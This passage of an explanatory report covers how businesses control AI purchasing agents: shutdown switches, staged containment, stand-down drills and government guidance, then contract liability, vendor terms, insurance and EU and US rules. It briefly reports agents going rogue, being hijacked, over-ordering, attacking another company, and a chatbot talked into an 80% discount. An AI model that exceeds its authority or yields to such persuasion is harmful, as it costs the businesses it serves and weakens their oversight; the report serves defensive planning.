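At the rates in this example, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month would set off about 100 false alarms. If each one shut the agent down, purchasing would stop about three times a day.

Stopping the agent by mistake can be expensive. Suppose the factory uses 100 valves a day, seven days a week, the agent reorders when 400 are left, and delivery takes three days. The agent shuts down on a Friday evening just as stock reaches 400, and nobody looks at the alarm until Monday morning. The new valves arrive on Thursday, but the factory has run out by Tuesday night and loses all of Wednesday's production. Having someone on call at the weekend would have prevented this, as would keeping another 100 valves in stock, at a cost of $3,000.

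Automatic action is still necessary, because an agent can do a lot of harm before anyone reads an alarm. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that the security company Check Point recommends stopping an agent immediately, without waiting for a person, if an attacker has taken it over. If the agent is merely pursuing its task too stubbornly, Check Point says it is usually better to block the dangerous step and offer a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, blocking with an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without protection.

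For purchasing, a sensible system would respond in stages. It could send an unusual order to a person while the agent carries on with other work. After several unusual orders in an hour, it could remove the agent's ordering rights but let it keep reading email and drafting orders for staff to send. If the agent tried to edit bank details or exceed a cumulative spending cap, the system could cancel all its tokens. The system should quarantine a suspicious email rather than stop the agent, because otherwise anyone who knew the address could halt purchasing by sending one.

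Shut-off tools are already on sale. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes one that ends an agent's program, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told the site that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A tool like this can end programs only on machines the buyer manages, so the buyer of a vendor-hosted agent would have to rely on blocking the agent's access.

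The two companies also have to agree on who can order the agent stopped, a question IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises about agents inside business software. A buyer that can cut off access itself still needs to know what will stop working when it does. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* relays advice to map which people and systems depend on an agent before removing it, and to keep its settings in case the company needs to restore it.

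None of these measures is reliable until someone has tested it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" to check that an agent told to stop has lost its access and stopped acting. The manufacturer could cancel the agent's tokens on a quiet afternoon, check its logs for later activity, and have staff place the day's orders by hand. After a real incident, it should confirm that the problem is contained before restarting the agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists this confirmation among voluntary US practices of October 2026, which the agencies wrote mainly for AI developers.

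### The Five Eyes advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend nearly all of these controls, but they also suggest considering ways to handle repetitive work without an agent, including dropping tasks of little value. They advise companies that do use agents to limit them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access.

The agencies advise starting small and extending an agent's access and independence in stages, with a way to withdraw both if the agent fails. People should approve high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or edit their logs, and they should automatically lose some permissions when they behave unexpectedly. The agencies want companies to do all this within their existing security programmes instead of creating a separate one for AI. Until standards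 improve, they say, companies should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The agencies don't define "low-risk", and their document is not entirely consistent about it. It explains how agents and people should jointly approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. The most workable reading is that an agent may do low-risk tasks alone and help with riskier ones if a person makes the decision.

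### Is "low-risk tasks only" too strict?

A business could object that the agencies count the risks of agents but not the benefits. The benefits are hard to measure, and most figures come from sellers. Microsoft forecasts that its agent will save Farmlands about 20 hours a week. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though keen users may be more productive anyway.

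Suppose the pump manufacturer also saves 20 hours a week at $40 an hour, or $41,600 a year. If a runaway agent could place $1.2 million of unwanted orders and the company lost the full amount, one such failure every 29 years would cancel out the savings. If a cap held the loss to $25,000, it would take a failure about every seven months to cancel them out. The business case for giving an agent ordering rights therefore depends heavily on the limits placed on it.

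Strict rules can also make a company less safe if staff evade them. Check Point warns that users will work around security that interrupts them too often. Anthropic says that repeated permission requests were pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, towards turning off permission checks. If a purchasing department bans agents, its buyers may connect their own.

These are good arguments against applying the rule to whole departments. An agent that reorders cheap, returnable parts from approved suppliers, under a cap, could reasonably count as low-risk even though it works in purchasing. But the agencies are also writing for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a failure could be far worse than ordering too many valves. The arguments are also much weaker for actions involving payments and bank details. These are rare enough for a person to check each one, so leaving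 them to the agent would save little time, and a single mistake could cost more than the agent saves in a year.

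## Who is liable, and what do the rules require?

The pump manufacturer's mistaken order for 4,000 valves instead of 400 included 3,600 it didn't need, which cost $108,000 at $30 each. Contract law determines whether the manufacturer owes the supplier that money, and whether it can recover any of it depends mostly on its agreement with the agent's vendor. Under US law and common vendor terms, the manufacturer is in a weak position on both questions.

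### Does the order bind the buyer?

In the United States, a contract made by an AI agent probably binds the company using the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that states can adopt, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, for example, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted UETA, and New York has a separate law on electronic signatures. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

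The manufacturer would struggle to deny the order was its own. UETA's official comments treat a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. One of their examples is a computer that orders goods based on inventory data. The drafters assumed in the 1990s that such programs would only follow preset rules, but they foresaw more autonomous ones and left courts room to account for them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's agents can probably make binding purchases.

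These laws only stop a company from escaping a contract on the grounds that a program made it. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, and a company can often cancel a mistaken order if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. A supplier that has received an order for 400 valves every month for five years has reason to question one for 4,000, but a new supplier doesn't.

The manufacturer can improve its legal position in advance by agreeing with its suppliers on a procedure for catching errors. Under UETA, if the manufacturer follows the procedure and a supplier doesn't, the manufacturer can cancel an order whose error the procedure would have caught. For example, suppliers could agree to phone before accepting any order more than twice as large as the last one. This costs very little and doesn't require the agent vendor's cooperation.

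It is harder to show that a supplier knew about a mistake if the supplier also uses a program. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, a trader's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, but the court held that they were binding. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, long before the trades. A supplier whose system accepts every order automatically could make a similar argument.

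Even if the order is binding, the manufacturer may owe much less than $108,000. If the manufacturer cancels before the valves ship, US sales law generally lets the supplier resell them and claim the difference between the order price and the resale price, plus its costs. If the valves resell for $27 each, that difference would be $10,800. A supplier that could have filled both orders may claim its lost profit instead. The manufacturer could owe more if the valves are custom-made and have no other buyer.

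Payments are harder to undo. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. So a company that gives its agent valid payment credentials can't expect the bank to refund the agent's mistakes.

### Can software exceed its authority in law?

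A human employee can bind a company if they have actual authority, meaning the company has told them they may act, or apparent authority, meaning the company has led outsiders to believe they may. If a clerk with a $5,000 limit ordered $120,000 of valves, the supplier could hold the company to the order only by showing that the clerk had apparent authority or that the company later approved the purchase.

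The manufacturer may not be able to use the same defence, even though it had also given its agent a $5,000 limit. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* points out that AI agents are IT systems, not agents in the legal sense, and advises Australian companies to assume they are liable for what their agents do. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) takes a similar view of US law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't argue that its software acted on its own.

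Some lawyers apply the doctrine of apparent authority to software. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. To rely on apparent authority, the customer would have had to show a reasonable belief that the business had approved the discount, which seems doubtful after an hour of haggling.

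The two approaches lead to the same result for most orders. Under both, a normal-looking order binds the buyer and an absurd one may not. They could differ on a large but believable order, such as the one for 4,000 valves. If the agent is a tool, the order is the manufacturer's own, and the manufacturer has to prove a mistake. If the agent's authority matters, the supplier has to show why it believed the agent was allowed to place an order that size.

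### The Amazon v. Perplexity ruling

The most important recent US ruling on an AI agent's acts concerns computer-access law, not contracts. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon won a court order in March 2026 temporarily barring the agent from its site, though the order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August.

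Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The court held that the agent is "a tool, not a person" under the federal law, and that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. One reason was that Comet sent its instructions through the customer's device, with no direct connection between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. A vendor-hosted purchasing agent often connects to other systems from the vendor's computers, so a court might decide a case about one differently.

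Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's warning that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. The ruling doesn't decide who pays for the valves, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with any claim that the agent, rather than the manufacturer, placed the order.

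### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide, that shows how a legislature might divide the risk (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to whomever the parties have agreed on or, if they have no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This holds even when the result is unexpected.

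An optional article offers the buyer a way out. The supplier couldn't rely on the order if two things were true:

1. The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order.
2. The supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer didn't expect it.

An order for 400,000 valves would probably meet both conditions, but the order for 4,000 is less clear. A manufacturer that had seen its agent misread quantities before could reasonably have expected another error, so it might fail the first condition even if the supplier was suspicious. The two companies can also agree to exclude the article, and a supplier that drafts the contract has an obvious reason to do so.

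The Model Law doesn't cover claims against the company that provides the system. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft from the European Law Institute, may eventually help businesses fill in details that the Model Law leaves to them. The draft had reached its seventh version by May, but the institute had not yet approved it.

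### Can the buyer recover from the vendor?

A vendor's standard terms usually limit a customer's claims in three ways. A disclaimer withdraws promises about how well the product works, a liability cap sets the most the vendor will pay, and an exclusion rules out certain losses. An indemnity helps the customer by committing the vendor to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the customer.

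Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain all four. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the output. Its liability is "limited to Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and excludes lost profits, lost production and the cost of substitute goods. The indemnity covers only claims about intellectual property, so it wouldn't help if the valve supplier sued over a cancelled order. These terms would apply directly if the manufacturer had built its own agent on Claude. If it had bought an agent that runs on Claude, the vendor would be Anthropic's customer, and only the vendor's terms would apply to the manufacturer.

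Under Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), Salesforce is "not responsible for any disclosure, modification or deletion of Customer Data" that results from access by an outside application, even one Salesforce has certified. Thieves used Drift's tokens through this kind of connection. The agreement also prohibits customers from using the service to monitor its performance or for benchmarking. This could be read to cover a monthly rerun of test invoices, so a buyer should get written permission. During a free trial, Salesforce accepts no liability, or at most $1,000 where the law doesn't allow it to exclude liability entirely, so a company that connects a trial agent to its real order system takes almost all the risk.

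Dickinson Wright says one of the biggest AI developers, which it doesn't name, updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Large customers can often negotiate better terms than the standard ones, and some courts won't enforce a liability cap after serious misconduct.

### A loss larger than the cap

Suppose the manufacturer pays its vendor $30,000 a year and can't cancel the order. It resells the 3,600 unwanted valves for $10 each and loses $72,000. The order also used up the company's monthly spending cap, which delayed an order for seals and cost the factory a day's production, worth $38,000. The total loss is $110,000.

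| Terms | The most the vendor would owe | Left with the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of the past year's fees, lost production excluded | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Same terms, but the agent has been in use for only three months | $7,500 | $102,500 |
| Cap of a year's fees, lost production included | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees, lost production excluded | $72,000 | $38,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees, lost production included | $90,000 | $20,000 |

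A buyer with limited bargaining power should therefore try to raise the liability cap first, because including lost production makes no difference while the cap is $30,000.

All of these figures assume that the vendor broke the contract. If it sold the agent "as is" and never promised that orders would be correct, it may owe nothing. The manufacturer also has to show what went wrong. Foley & Lardner point out that the cause could be the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of supervision, and a different company may be responsible for each. The vendor usually holds the best evidence, and Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that the result of many such disputes will depend on which side can prove its version of events.

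### What buyers' lawyers ask for

Hunton's *“Rogue” AI Agents* and Foley & Lardner recommend many of the same clauses. The last column applies them to the valve order.

| Clause | What the contract should contain | Effect on the valve order |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous action | The values and quantities above which a person must approve | An order above the limit could be a breach of contract |
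| Model and feature changes | Restrictions on changing what the agent does, with notice | The manufacturer could retest the agent first |
| Audit rights | Access to decision logs, and the vendor's help in an investigation | The manufacturer could find out why the agent ordered 4,000 |
| Incident reporting | A deadline for telling the customer about security failures and unauthorised actions | The manufacturer could suspend ordering if the same fault had hit another customer |
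| Override | A working off switch, and a rule on who pays if it fails | The vendor could owe for orders placed after the manufacturer tried to stop the agent |
| Data quality | Who checks the data the agent relies on | The vendor couldn't simply blame the stock records |
| Liability | A realistic cap, exceptions to the excluded losses, and insurance | The manufacturer could recover more, from a vendor able to pay |

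The limit on autonomous action may be the most useful of these, because without it the manufacturer may be unable to claim that the vendor breached the contract. Vendors can also accept it fairly easily, since they can make their software refuse orders above the limit. A promise that the agent will never make mistakes would protect the manufacturer more, but no sensible vendor would agree to one.

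### What insurance covers

Business insurance may not cover the valve order, because most policies are written for other kinds of loss. General liability insurance pays for injuries, damaged property and a few other harms to outsiders, but not for excess purchases. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and system failures, and crime insurance covers theft and fraud. If a rogue agent places a bad order with no attacker involved, the loss can fall outside all three.

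Insurance is more likely to cover a payment to a thief's bank account, but it may not. Crime policies often cover invoice fraud only up to a lower limit, and some require that the thief deceived an employee. If the thief deceived an agent and no employee saw the request, the insurer could dispute the claim. A buyer should get the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers an AI agent's actions.

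Some insurers have been removing AI coverage from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Because such exclusions are optional, two companies with otherwise similar policies may have very different protection.

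In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering specialist insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for claims caused by AI tools that perform badly. It was designed to pay when a tool performs worse than the insurer expected when it wrote the policy, so a single bad order from an otherwise reliable agent might not qualify. It also focused on claims by outsiders, so it might not cover the manufacturer's own loss.

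### Which rules already apply

No law in force in the EU or the United States deals specifically with purchasing agents, though several EU laws affect them indirectly. The Five Eyes guidance has no legal force.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Who it covers | What it requires about suppliers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, directly | Companies that provide or use AI in the EU | Model providers must give technical information to vendors that build on their models | Partly in force; the strictest duties delayed |
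| DORA | Yes, directly | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, plus technology suppliers the EU designates as critical | A register of technology contracts, required contract terms, exit plans | In force since January 2025 |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Managing security risks from direct suppliers | In force where countries have passed laws; the deadline was October 2024 |
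| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, directly | Makers and sellers of software and connected devices | Checks on components from other companies, and an SBOM | Reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Nothing compulsory | Still in development |

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that orders valves is very unlikely to count as high-risk. But since August 2026, providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule would cover an agent that emails a supplier's staff.

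The high-risk duties were also due to take effect in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company that uses agents for hiring should check the final text before relying on the delay.

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has the most detailed rules on suppliers. A bank stays fully responsible when it uses an outside technology company. Its contracts must state where the supplier processes data and require the supplier to help during incidents. Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier, and set conditions for subcontracting. Vendors that sell to European banks already have to accept such terms, so the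 pump manufacturer could reasonably ask for them too.

NIS2 would probably cover the pump manufacturer itself if it is European and has 50 or more staff, because the directive's list of sectors includes makers of machinery, including pumps. The manufacturer would have to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, including the agent's vendor, and give the authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Several countries missed the deadline for passing their own versions of the directive, so the details depend on where the company is. The Commission also proposed amendments in January 2026.

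The Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to software that customers install or that comes with a device. An agent that a buyer runs on its own machines would normally be covered, but one sold purely as an online service often wouldn't. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively using it. The duties to build products securely and provide updates start on 11 December 2027.

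In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) also has an unfinished guide on agent identity. Following NIST's publications is voluntary, but a contract can make them binding by referring to them, and a court may consider them when deciding whether a company was careless.

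### What the rules leave out

A contract between a buyer and its vendor gives little protection to anyone else. If a company's agents cancel someone's gym place or attack another company, such as Hugging Face, the victim has to rely on other laws. Hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody knew what the agent was doing. Dickinson Wright reports that the non-profit LASST has sued OpenAI under the same California law that Amazon used. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may help LASST in one respect, because OpenAI was itself using the agents, but LASST would still have to address the question of intent.

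US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in October 2026 that would make the builders and business users of agents liable when those agents hack someone. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. The bill is aimed at hacking, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent ordered unwanted goods.

Companies can't claim under Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for injury, damage to personal property and lost data without proving that the maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

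Losses caused by a fourth party, such as the vendor's model provider, are just as hard to recover. Suppose the agent ordered 4,000 valves because the provider had released a faulty update. The manufacturer has no contract with the provider, and without one, many US courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The manufacturer can sue the vendor, but it can recover only up to the vendor's liability cap, and the vendor's claim against the provider may be capped too. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for losses from suspending its service, including when one of its suppliers cuts it off. Of the rules in the table, only DORA sets detailed requirements for how buyers deal with subcontractors, and it applies only to finance.
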